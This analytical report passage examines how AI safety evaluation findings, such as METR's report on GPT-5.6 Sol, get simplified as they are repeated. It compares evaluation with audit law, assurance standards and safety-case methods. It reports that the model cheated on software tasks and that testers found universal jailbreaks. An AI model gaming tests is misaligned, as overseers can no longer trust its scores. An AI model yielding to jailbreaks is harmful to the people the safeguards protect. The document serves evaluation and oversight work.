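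The summary also leaves out which threshold METR meant. METR wrote that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. In the same card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the model does not reach even the lower "High" threshold. OpenAI has its own tests to support this, but METR's conclusion would also be true of a model between the two thresholds. Someone who finds the METR summary among OpenAI's evidence on self-improvement could easily think that METR had confirmed the stronger claim.

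Journalists and vendors had less space and a stronger reason to simplify, and the finding about cheating became broader as they repeated it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains well why the estimates differ but omits OpenAI's right of approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also reports that METR found the numbers unreliable. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* is a vendor's page for business leaders deciding whether to use the model.

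| Writer | Wording about the cheating | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR | "higher than any public model we have evaluated on our ReAct agent harness" | The original, about the detected rate |
| OpenAI | "unusually high detected rate" | No comparison and no scaffold |
| Transformer | "any public model we have evaluated" | The quotation stops before the scaffold, and "detected" is gone |
| The Decoder | "highest rate of cheating ever recorded among all publicly tested models" | METR's own tests have become everyone's |
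| Enterprise DNA | "highest rate ever recorded" | No comparison group at all |

The missing conditions affect whether the statement is true. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in 15%. OpenAI printed those figures one page after the METR summary. The institute could read the full reasoning of only the newer model, which, if it made any difference, should have made that model's cheating easier to detect. As far as METR could detect, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than every earlier model in METR's software tasks on METR's scaffold, but it did not do so in every test.

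A short article can keep such conditions. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* retains the word "detected" and explains that a time horizon is neither continuous running time nor a universal measure of performance. That warning is useful to a buyer, because a company that took "11.3 hours" to mean that the model could work unattended for a full day would be giving it tasks so long that it fails half of them.

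A report's summary can also leave out conditions that appear later in the same document. OpenAI worked with the AI Security Institute to test OpenAI's safeguards against universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different prohibited requests. The institute found such jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These details are on page 77, while the second page has a list of the six most important things to know. In that list, OpenAI writes that it fixes and retests reported jailbreaks "so that gaps are addressed". An executive who read only the list would not learn that the institute expected more gaps to remain.

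### Who may rely on an audit

Company accounts have the same problem. Auditors write for a company's shareholders, but lenders, suppliers and possible buyers read the accounts too. In *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the highest court for most British cases, had to decide which of these readers an auditor owes a duty of care.

Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, and then taken the company over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000 and that the auditors had been negligent in failing to notice. The court assumed for the sake of argument that Caparo was right about the facts, and asked whether the auditors owed it a duty of care.

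The judges decided that the auditors were not liable to Caparo. Caparo already owned some Fidelity shares when the accounts went out to shareholders, so it was among the people the audit was for. But Parliament required audits so that shareholders as a body could supervise the directors, for example by voting at meetings. Caparo had used the accounts for a different purpose, to decide whether to buy more shares.

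Lord Bridge contrasted advice given to a known person for a known transaction with a statement in general circulation, which strangers might use for purposes its maker had no reason to expect. Lord Oliver said a duty would usually arise when the adviser knows what the advice is for and knows that it will reach a particular person, or a member of an identifiable group, for that purpose. In the usual case, the adviser also knows that this person is likely to act on the advice without making their own inquiries, and the person does so and suffers a loss.

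These conditions correspond closely to two parts of a reliance claim: who relies and for what purpose. If a bank commissioned an evaluator to test its transfer agent, the evaluator would know both. If the bank instead relied on METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol after finding it online, METR wouldn't know who was using the post or for what purpose.

*Caparo* is about who can recover money, however, and the judges didn't hold that Caparo was foolish to believe the accounts. A reader can have good reason to believe a report and no legal claim if it turns out to be wrong. Conversely, a bank whose contract with an evaluator entitles it to damages might still have no good reason to trust the evaluator's work.

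British auditors now commonly state in their reports that they accept responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body. The wording spread after a Scottish judge in 2002 allowed a bank to pursue a claim against the auditors of a company it had lent to. METR's footnote similarly identifies the kind of reliance that METR did not offer to support, though the public can still read the evaluation and learn from it.

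### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also check things other than accounts, such as a company's reported carbon emissions. The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It distinguishes the practitioner who does the checking, the party responsible for the subject, and the intended users, the people or groups the practitioner expects to use the report. The practitioner must judge the subject against suitable criteria that the intended users can see. If the criteria were designed for a specific purpose, the practitioner must warn readers that the information may not be suitable for other purposes.

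ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion in positive form, for example that a company's emissions figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion in negative form, that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error.

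A negative conclusion is of little use to readers who do not know how much work the practitioner did. Someone who examined ten refunds and someone who examined 10,000 could both truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarize the work, and a limited assurance report must also state that its assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

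Much of this would transfer well to AI. An evaluator could name the intended users and the decision it had in mind, state the criteria, and describe how much it checked. For the refund agent, it might name online shops that pay ordinary refunds as the intended users. The bank would then see that the report was not written for it. Readers could also tell a positive finding from a failure to find anything, which matters when a model may recognise the test.

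The labels themselves would be harder to transfer. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment would probably not qualify even as limited assurance. A practitioner giving limited assurance must obtain some evidence about the subject itself, but Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether the claims followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it. They don't claim to give assurance at either level, and they disclose how little they had to work with.

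### Where the comparison with auditing fails

An auditor can check accounts against detailed accounting standards. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught their models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, an evaluator could follow ISAE 3000's format perfectly and still have no suitable criteria to apply.

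This objection is weaker for ordinary uses. A wrong refund is easy to define, and evaluators could check a claimed error rate by sampling payments, so they could give something like reasonable assurance about the refund agent's payments long before anyone could give it about a frontier model's intentions.

Financial accounts also describe a year that has ended, so an auditor's opinion on last year's profit stays correct even if the company later goes bankrupt. Most readers of an AI evaluation want to know how a system will behave in the future, and a new model version or scaffold can make the evaluator's evidence obsolete within weeks.

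British law also gives a company's auditor the right to see its books and demand explanations from its staff, and the company can't edit the auditor's report. AI companies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves who can examine their models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute for testing. The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but the earlier refusal shows that a developer can choose which models outsiders examine.

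Independence is another weak point. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to follow an accountant's rules. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

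Auditors are not perfectly independent, since the companies they audit pay them. But professional rules limit their financial and personal ties, and a breach can bring penalties. METR's disclosures let readers discount its findings, though readers have no easy way to know by how much. The concern about authority seems more serious than the one about friendships, because even an evaluator with no social ties can do little if the company can end its access.

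### What evaluators now disclose

METR has started opening its reports by stating what it saw and what the developer could remove. These terms varied a good deal in 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its full reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions |
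| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of Anthropic's August report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, only minor changes after feedback |
| Research on automation, November | A private version of the August report and much other non-public data | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A right of veto can matter even if a developer never uses it. If a developer let ten favourable reviews go ahead and quietly blocked an unfavourable one, readers might conclude that outsiders always agree with the developer. There is no sign that this happened with METR, whose reviews contain plenty of criticism. But where a developer has a veto, readers can't rule out a blocked review from the published ones alone.

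Anthropic changed its approach in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that METR will have access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all its safety evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. It expects evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong and not to own shares in the company.

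*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

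These terms deal with the problem of the unpublished eleventh review, but not with Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic still grants the access voluntarily. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the researchers' daily access but not their authority, because a bank can't remove its regulator's inspectors.

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but METR had taken on the work earlier, under the old terms, so the reviewers had only the internal report. A reader who knew only the date might well assume that they had employee-like access.

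Giving evaluators greater access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more information than the misalignment review. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. It is reasonable to worry about speeding them up, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast.

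The redactions are a problem for readers because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR acknowledges. Readers would lose little by seeing only METR's conclusion if the evidence pointed clearly in one direction, but where experts could reasonably disagree, readers have to accept METR's judgement and can't compare it with anyone else's. METR reduces this problem somewhat by listing which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

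The public can miss claims that appear only in the private version of a report. For example, Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that a factor above 2 was plausible.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Public evidence gives deployers little reason to assume that a developer has fixed a problem found by an outside evaluator. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, draws on 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. It identifies 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and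 described a problem that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

The researchers judged 179 of the findings to involve significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

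The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, which can include findings that companies acted on. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. The true share of unaddressed findings could therefore be much lower. A documented response also doesn't prove that a problem is solved. OpenAI's work on the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks appears to meet the definition of a response, because the system card describes the fix and names the institute, but the institute expected similar jailbreaks to follow.

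An undocumented fix, however, is of limited use to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. The bank can't count on a safeguard it doesn't know exists. It would have to ask the developer or repeat the test, and a small shop probably couldn't do either.

Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center researchers compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Of these, follow-up would help deployers most directly, because it would record whether a published finding still applied to the current model.

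### What the law requires developers to pass on

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties. A software firm that sells a refund agent based on GPT-5.6 would be entitled to it, and a retailer that built its own agent probably would be too.

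The Act's list of minimum contents is mostly technical and includes the tasks the model is intended for, acceptable uses, the format of inputs and outputs, the means of integration and information about training data. Evaluation results are not on that list. They belong to a separate set of documents that the provider must keep and give to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. A regulator can therefore obtain test results that the software firm may never see, unless the firm can argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations.

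A retailer that buys a finished agent is in a weaker position. The Act requires detailed instructions for users of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, but a refund agent would probably not be in that class. The retailer would therefore depend on whatever information the software firm chose to pass on.

These duties for model providers have applied since August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

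California requires publication through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

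Anyone can read these summaries, so a retailer has the same rights as a software firm. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a developer could comply fully without publishing anything useful about wrong refunds. The Act also doesn't require a developer to reproduce an evaluator's conditions or to disclose that it had a right to approve the evaluator's report.

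Some of the Act's other rules could help indirectly. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the nature of the redaction and, as far as possible without defeating its purpose, explain the reason for it. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A summary that dropped a crucial condition could conceivably break that rule. But if the summary links to METR's full post, it would be hard to show that leaving out something like METR's footnote was materially misleading.

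*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it allows government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In late 2026 California is still settling how to apply the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, officials would have little means of verifying companies' claims.

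Britain has no comparable duties for frontier developers. In *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called in November 2026 for independent verification of developers' safety claims. Verification would give deployers more reason to believe those claims, but it wouldn't ensure that they learn the conditions under which the claims hold. A verifier could confirm that a claim is true of the tests without telling the retailer that the tests didn't cover refunds. Barrett and colleagues call for safety cases that customers can build on. These would address the problem more directly, because the developer would have to state its conditions in a form that a deployer could check against its own use.

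## Methods that separate the two kinds of claim

For customers to build on a developer's safety case, it must separate the developer's findings from the customer's decision. Nobody has a complete method for this, but safety engineers, test theorists, car makers and drug regulators have each developed part of one.

### Separating a safety argument from the reasons to believe it

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review strongly criticised safety cases for box-ticking at the expense of managing risk. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) traced many such problems to putting everything into a single argument. Safety case writers would include anything that might bear on safety, which made the argument long and rambling, and neither they nor the reviewers could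 easily see which steps were weak or missing.

One proposed method is to write two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it deals with each hazard. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. For an insulin pump, "the alarm sounds when insulin runs low" would belong in the safety argument, and "the testers used the current version of the pump" would belong in the confidence argument.

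The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, which are marks on the links of the safety argument's diagram. Each mark shows where the author has asserted something that needs its own justification. There are three kinds, which an example about an insulin pump illustrates:

- **Inference.** The author argues that the pump is adequately safe for routine use because the designers have dealt with hazards such as excess insulin, infection and electric shock. The confidence argument has to explain why dealing with those hazards is enough.
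- **Context.** The author takes a list of hazards and a description of the patients for granted. The confidence argument has to explain why both are accurate and suit this pump.
- **Evidence.** The author cites test results. The confidence argument has to explain why this type of test suits the claim and why readers should trust that the testers did it properly.

Context points can reveal gaps that look like mere wording. The pump's safety argument treats infusions the patient commanded separately from those the patient didn't. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so the author has to decide which category includes commands from a hacker. If the definitions leave that unclear, the argument might not cover those commands.

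Some gaps in knowledge will always remain. Hawkins and colleagues let a safety case's author accept a gap if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or if the gap barely affects the rest of the argument. For example, a word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document, but nobody has reported such a fault in the software, and tests of the finished pump would probably expose the error. If neither condition holds, the author can look for more evidence, or the company can change the design or restrict the pump's use.

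Hawkins and colleagues also want authors to check whether several lines of argument share a gap. If Anthropic's August report had included separate confidence arguments for the sub-claims about pervasive misalignment, the claim that people would notice such misalignment would have appeared three times, making the overlap hard to miss. This benefit is plausible but largely untested, since Hawkins and colleagues reported only preliminary experience with the method.

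Confidence in a claim is also different from permission to rely on it. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure of the property claim that a payment agent's failure rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%. A bank that needs a rate below 0.025% then has strong reason not to use the agent. Even with the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", a clinic still has to decide whether it suits a patient who can't hear the alarm.

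The method doesn't fully separate facts from judgements about risk, either. The definition of "adequately safe" is part of the safety argument's context, and the confidence argument has to show that the definition is appropriate, which test records can't do. A reader could easily mistake a carefully documented definition for one that patients or regulators have accepted.

### Claims that depend on the operator

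A design may be safe only if people use and maintain it in a certain way. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) therefore adds operational claim points, which mark where the design argument depends on what happens after delivery. The operator then writes a separate argument for each one.

For the insulin pump, one such point concerns the assumption of routine use, which hospitals can support with written procedures and audits. Patients at home need training and follow-up, every three months for children and the newly diagnosed and every 12 months for established patients. The list of hazards gets two marks because one person has to show that the designers' list was complete and another has to show that staff will notice new hazards later.

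In another example, an airliner's emergency chute deploys whenever a door opens, unless the crew has switched the door to manual. Engineers can show that the mechanism works, but not that the crew will switch the doors after every normal flight. The airline supports that second claim with training, rehearsals and a check by another person. If managers later considered dropping the check to save time, they could see which safety claim they would be weakening.

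AI developers could mark dependencies in this way, for example where a test result assumes that the deployer reviews the model's actions each day. But Fenn and colleagues have so far only illustrated the method, and they leave cases with several operators for future work. A frontier model may have many thousands of deployers, and the developer will never meet most of them.

### Side-claims and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

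In his 2015 account, Rushby accepted steps that fall short of proof, but Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). They argue that if the smaller claims merely suggest the larger one, either the step is a fallacy or the safety case's author has left something out. They say the author should write down the missing part as a side-claim, so that it and the smaller claims together logically imply the larger one.

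Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. The side-claim is that the list is complete and that the engineers have considered the hazards both individually and in combination. Writing down the side-claim gives reviewers a specific statement to challenge, though it doesn't make the claim true.

Assurance 2.0 also separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures were accurate, but they covered only planes that had survived, so the higher figure for the fuselage didn't mean that the armour should go there. The statistician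 Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines were often not coming back, and that the armour should go where the returning planes had few holes.

Separating the two claims this way would expose many of the bridging claims that AI reports omit. It doesn't by itself produce a reliance claim, because the "useful" claim is usually still about the system, such as the claim that a program contains no unreachable code.

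Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence from four perspectives: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives deliberate challenge, and how much risk the remaining doubts pose.

To judge soundness, an assessor has to weigh the evidence, which means asking how much it changed anyone's mind. One measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log (probability of the claim given the evidence ÷ probability of the claim before it)

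If evidence raises an expert's confidence from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.26 using base-10 logarithms, which Bloomfield and Rushby call lukewarm. The score is zero if the expert was already 90% sure and the evidence doesn't change that, however impressive it looks.

A similar formula shows why more of the same testing soon adds little. When a second piece of evidence arrives,

new confidence = old confidence × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it overall)

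Suppose an assessor is 50% sure of a claim after a set of clean tests, and further checks are certain to be clean if the claim is true. If the assessor thinks another batch of similar tests has a 95% chance of being clean, a clean batch raises their confidence only to 53%. If they think a different kind of inspection has only a 60% chance of being clean, a clean result raises their confidence to 83%.

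Reviewers challenge an argument by attaching defeaters to any part they doubt. Until somebody investigates a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. If the defeater is right, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or show that the flaw is too small to matter. If it is wrong, the refutation stays on file for later reviewers with the same doubt. Small doubts can remain, but the author has to consider them together as well as individually, since ten unresolved results from a code-checking tool, for instance, might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

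Bloomfield and Rushby wrote this method mainly for systems such as flight controls, and they say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so a developer who follows the method honestly may be left with many side-claims it can't support.

### What happened when researchers put numbers on a frontier AI case

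Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyberattack template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues. A developer can't test whether its model enables kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. Under the template, the developer instead watches for new kinds of attack after release and responds quickly.

The part they worked on is the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring would take at most one day, revising the safety case five, and shutting the model down one. A side-claim is that there is no delay between these stages. One defeater is that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure.

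They then gave each element an invented probability.

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within a day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Staff take the model offline within a day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| There is no delay between stages | – | 80% | 80% |

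Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives 17% confidence that the whole process takes at most seven days. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total 150% here, so it gives zero confidence. For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. A case with 50 such elements at that level would reach only about 70%.

These results partly reflect flaws in the calculation. If the developer deleted the claim about taking the model offline, the product would rise from 17% to 31%, although the argument would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this problem, explaining that the remaining claims would no longer imply the conclusion. In August 2025 they added a note saying that they no longer recommend either method for general use, because they had developed more precise ones that account for why the smaller claims support the larger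 one. Multiplication also assumes that the elements are independent. If one well-funded team handled all three stages, the stages would tend to succeed or fail together, and the product would probably be too low.

Other methods have had similar trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Research continues, though, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a logic with separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This could help a regulator distinguish a claim with strong evidence for and against it from one that nobody has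 investigated.

Barrett and colleagues also used language models in the role of the experts who estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training could make the same mistake. They concluded that the estimates are better for comparing versions of an argument than for stating how much confidence it deserves. They still found estimating worthwhile because it can lead authors to improve the case.

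Even a reliable confidence figure would be easy to misread. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The remaining 5% is the chance that this limit is wrong, not the chance of a catastrophe, so a decision-maker also needs to know how wrong the limit might be. If the annual chance were one in 1,000 when the limit is wrong, the overall annual chance would be about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the stated limit. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who wants to justify a probability of harm should state it in the claim itself, separately from confidence in the argument.

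The top claim in their example is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They recommend defining "unacceptable" by the amount of money or number of lives lost, but the method offers no way to decide whose figures to use.

### Interpreting a score and using it

A school can use one mathematics test to grade pupils, judge teachers or decide who needs extra lessons, but evidence that supports one use may not support the others. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, therefore holds that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not to the test. His method is to set out all the inferences from the test answers to the decision and the assumptions behind them (the interpretation and use argument), and then examine whether they hold up (the validity argument).

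Suppose a university gives new students an algebra test and sends those with low scores to a remedial course before they study calculus. The university has to assume that:

1. The markers scored the answers correctly.
2. Students would get similar scores on another set of similar questions.
3. The test measures the algebra that students need for calculus.
4. Students with low scores do better in calculus if they take the remedial course first.

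The first three assumptions concern what the score means, and the fourth concerns its use. A perfect algebra test would not justify the policy if the remedial course were useless. To find out whether the course helps, the university would have to compare students who took it with similar students who didn't.

AI evaluation needs the same distinction. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access did better during practice, but worse than the others once they had to work without it. The practice scores accurately measured what students could do with help, but a school that treated them as a measure of learning would have adopted a tool that left its students worse off. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided this harm.

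Researchers have begun to apply this theory to AI benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts Kane's two parts into four repeatable steps and has researchers specify the conditions under which every part of the intended inference would be valid.

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, takes a similar approach with an 18-item benchmark that tests whether models can tell an instruction they should follow from one that merely appears in a quotation or document. Reynolds intends the results to be used for finding faults in test items, graders and particular model set-ups. They don't support certifying a model for deployment or ranking vendors, which Reynolds treats as new uses that each need their own evidence.

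The pilot shows why that restriction matters. A language model graded 54 answers, and its verdicts matched Reynolds's on 67% to 98% of them, depending on the category. But it agreed with Reynolds on none of the answers Reynolds had labelled risky. Most answers were harmless, so a grader could agree with Reynolds most of the time and still be useless for finding risky ones.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" for decisions about people, such as hiring and medical care. The institution has to state the claim it relies on, support it with evidence and use it only as far as that evidence allows. The case also sets out what the institution must do if the support fails, such as gather more evidence, narrow the use, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. The people affected can challenge both the claim and its role in the decision. This goes further than the engineering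 methods, which mostly deal with flaws by changing the system or the argument and give a rejected job applicant no way to object.

Kane's method can't stop people from giving a result a new meaning. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that a validity argument supports a result under a specific interpretation and use, but doesn't by itself show whether people in a new setting have come to take the result to mean something broader. Others broadened METR's finding about cheating in this way as they repeated it. A careful reader who knew the original argument could see that the broader claim needed new evidence, but most readers of a vendor's page would not have that argument in front of them.

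### Parts for cars the supplier has never seen

A company that makes microchips for cars may not know whether a customer will use them to control the brakes or the windows. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, allows a supplier to develop such a part as a "safety element out of context", without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and conditions, designs the part to meet them and gives customers a record of the assumptions. The company that builds the part into a vehicle, called the integrator, has to confirm that the assumptions hold for that vehicle.

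Suppose a supplier assumes that a separate circuit will cut the power within 50 milliseconds of the chip signalling a fault. The car maker finds that its own circuit takes 200 milliseconds. It can change the circuit, ask the supplier for a different chip, or show that the longer delay is harmless in this car. The supplier's test results are still correct, but the car maker can't rely on them until it has dealt with the difference.

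This division of work is sensible because the supplier knows the part, the integrator knows the vehicle, and each can see from the list of assumptions what the other needs. An AI developer could do much the same for deployers by listing the tools, spending limits and human checks that its results depend on.

The comparison has limits. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, but a language model can give a harmful answer without malfunctioning. Car makers cover hazards of that sort in a separate standard, ISO 21448. An integrator can measure 50 milliseconds, whereas an assumption such as "users behave much like those in the tests" is vague and may stop being true without anyone noticing. A large car maker can insist on answers from its suppliers, while a small shop is unlikely to get them from a frontier developer.

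### Context of use in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI models that help answer questions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has companies begin with the question they want to answer and then define the model's context of use, meaning its specific role and scope in answering that question. They then assess the risk, plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

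The risk depends on how much influence the model has on the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The risk is high if the model alone decides, and lower if the model is one of several sources of evidence. A company whose model isn't good enough can therefore improve the model or give it less influence on the decision.

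Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the FDA's framework assesses the credibility of a model's output for a specific context of use, so credibility in one context doesn't carry over to another. Within a context, the kinds of claim are hard to separate because the FDA uses "credibility" for trust in a model's performance, established through evidence. That one word covers how the model performs, how strong the evidence is and whether the performance is good enough for the purpose. A company could therefore report that its model is credible without making clear which of these was in doubt.

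The guidance was still a draft, with no legal force, in February 2026, when Davies (2026) described in *The FDA* what companies would be expected to do under it. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that the FDA and its European counterpart had meanwhile published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which are also risk-based.

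### Evaluation Cards

All of these methods depend on reports of how the tests were done. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published test results for AI models and puts them into a common format. The researchers derived the format from a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

Each card traces a score to what was measured. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-question version, as reported by one testing company. A card also shows whether the report gives enough detail to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same test agree.

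Readers can choose between two views. The view for researchers lists the missing settings by name, while the summary view uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary view also describes each benchmark under three headings: what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

When Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, they found large gaps:

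- 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.
- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the format calls for.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

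A test can be sound even if its card omits a setting. The most common omissions were the limit on answer length and the temperature, and some models don't let testers choose the temperature. A complete card can also describe a poor test, because Reuel and colleagues measure how much a report discloses, not how rigorous the test was. They deliberately give no grades or pass marks, which avoids presenting good documentation as proof of safety but means buyers must look elsewhere to learn whether a score is high enough. The "intended for" heading gives the benchmark's purpose, which may have little to do with the buyer's.

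### What each method makes explicit

| Method | Property | Conditions | Confidence | Purpose | Relying party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
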